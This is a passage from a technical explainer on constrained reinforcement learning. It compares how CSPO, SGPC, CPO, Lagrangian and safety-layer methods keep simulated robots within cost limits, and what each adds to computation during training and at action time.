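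The formula comes from the shortest route back to the limit. If cost is roughly linear, the policy's parameters have to move a distance of excess / slope, so a steeper slope requires a smaller move, and a larger one would overshoot. The two-route agent that always takes the quick route has an excess of 2 and a slope of 5, so the distance is 0.4, which would take it exactly to the best policy. With α = 0.5, CSPO would aim to remove half the excess.

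The actual update also includes a reward term, which can outweigh the correction. In the two-route example with α = 1, the correction adds only 2/25 = 0.08 to a price that has to reach 2. The proof that CSPO reduces the excess at each step doesn't apply to this example, because it requires an excess above 50/α = 50 and the largest possible excess is 2. A neural network has different slopes, so the experiments are a better guide to how useful the correction is.

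In each round of training, the algorithm computes one extra gradient, the cost gradient, and then holds it fixed. With up to ten passes over each round of data, this adds perhaps a tenth to the work of computing the policy's gradients. Belouadah and colleagues call the overhead minimal.

Late in training, CSPO kept its cost within the limit of 25 on all nine simulated robot tasks in its tests. It usually had the best reward among the methods that met the limit, though on the cheetah task it earned 30% less than the best of them. It recovered from violations faster than Lagrangian PPO, taking 3.1 rounds instead of 7.1 on the task where a point robot reaches goals, and 5.2 instead of 14.0 on a task with a four-legged robot. A round is 20,000 steps, or 20 full episodes, so the agent was still over the limit for about 60 episodes on the first task. CSPO doesn't guarantee a feasible policy during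 training.

Some tuning is still needed. Belouadah and colleagues used α = 0.85 for running tasks and 0.3 for navigation. A rule that automatically sets α in proportion to the excess controlled costs similarly well but didn't consistently improve reward.

### SGPC: more work in training, none afterwards

*SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) addresses the same oscillation in agents that learn from stored data. During each policy update, the algorithm generates random variations of the action that the policy proposes in a sampled state. The cost critic scores the original action and the variations. If a nearby variation has a sufficiently lower predicted violation, the algorithm trains the policy to move towards it. A second coefficient controls how strongly it does so. Unlike λ, this coefficient doesn't fall when the policy becomes safe, so the correction returns at full strength as soon as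 the policy crosses the limit again.

The check compares an action's future cost with the whole budget, so it ignores the cost already incurred. In the two-route example, quick has a future cost of exactly 6 at C and would pass the check, even for an agent whose policy costs 8. Only the ordinary Lagrange multiplier would then be left to correct the policy.

SGPC scores 16 candidate actions per state on running tasks and 64 on navigation tasks, counting the original action. With 256 states in each batch, each policy update needs 4,096 or 16,384 evaluations of the cost critic. A graphics processor can do many of these at the same time, so running time should increase much less than the amount of arithmetic. Scoring more candidates doesn't reliably lower the average cost. On a one-legged hopping task, one version of SGPC had an average cost of 4 with 16 candidates, 42 with 64, 19 with 256 and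 1 with 1,024.

That version, which builds on the standard algorithm SAC, kept its average cost within a limit of 25 on all eight tasks in the main comparison, while the ordinary Lagrangian version of SAC exceeded the limit on four. But SGPC's average costs were between 0 and 14.4, so it left much of the allowed cost unused. On a button-pressing task it also earned less reward than the Lagrangian version, 29.4 against 32.6.

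### The cost of experience

Methods that reuse stored data usually need fewer steps in the environment. When Liu and colleagues trained SGPC and CPO for 3 million steps each on a task where a point robot reaches goals, SGPC earned a reward of 25.6 and CPO earned 7.1. CPO was still improving on several tasks, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may need more experience. In experiments by Belouadah and colleagues, CPO earned 22.6 on a similar task after 10 million steps. The two set-ups differ in their details, but CPO's higher reward after more steps suggests that much of its disadvantage at 3 million steps was due to slow learning.

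On a robot that acts 20 times a second, 3 million steps take about 42 hours and 10 million take about 139. A few extra critic evaluations per update add little to that time, but they matter more in a fast simulator, where steps take less time.

Satija and colleagues point out that CPO also needs a large batch of data for each update to estimate H accurately. They make no claim about how many samples their own method needs. Its backward critic can only use data from the current policy, so the method can't easily reduce the number of samples it needs by reusing stored data, as SGPC does.

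Both recent comparisons used OmniSafe, a software library that implements many constrained methods in a common framework. This removes some of the implementation differences that made the earlier Lyapunov comparisons hard to interpret. But both gave every method the same number of environment steps, so slow updates did not count against a method. Liu and colleagues report no running times. Finding out which method reaches a given reward in the least time would also require timing them on the same machine.

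### Computation before each action

After training, most of these agents run like any other. The main exceptions are the agents with a safety layer.

| Method | Added during training | Added before each action afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian methods | A cost critic and a price | Nothing |
| CPO | A cost critic, two conjugate-gradient calculations and a line search | Nothing |
| Backward values with a safety layer | Two cost critics and a projection | Two cost critics and a projection |
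| Lyapunov action projection | A cost critic, a baseline policy and a projection | A cost critic, a baseline policy and a projection |
| Sauté RL | One more input | One more input and a subtraction |
| Budget-conditioned reachability | A separate stage to learn least costs, and one more input | One more input and a budget calculation |
| CSPO | A cost critic, a price and one more gradient per round | Nothing |
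| SGPC | A cost critic, two prices and 16 or 64 scored actions per state | Nothing |

For the cheetah, the policy network of Satija and colleagues has about 7,300 weights, and each of the two cost critics has about 14,000. Choosing an action with the safety layer takes roughly five times as much arithmetic as running the policy alone, plus the gradient for the projection. Networks this small would still run quickly on an ordinary processor, but the extra work could become a problem if the critics had to process camera images or the robot had to act thousands of times a second.
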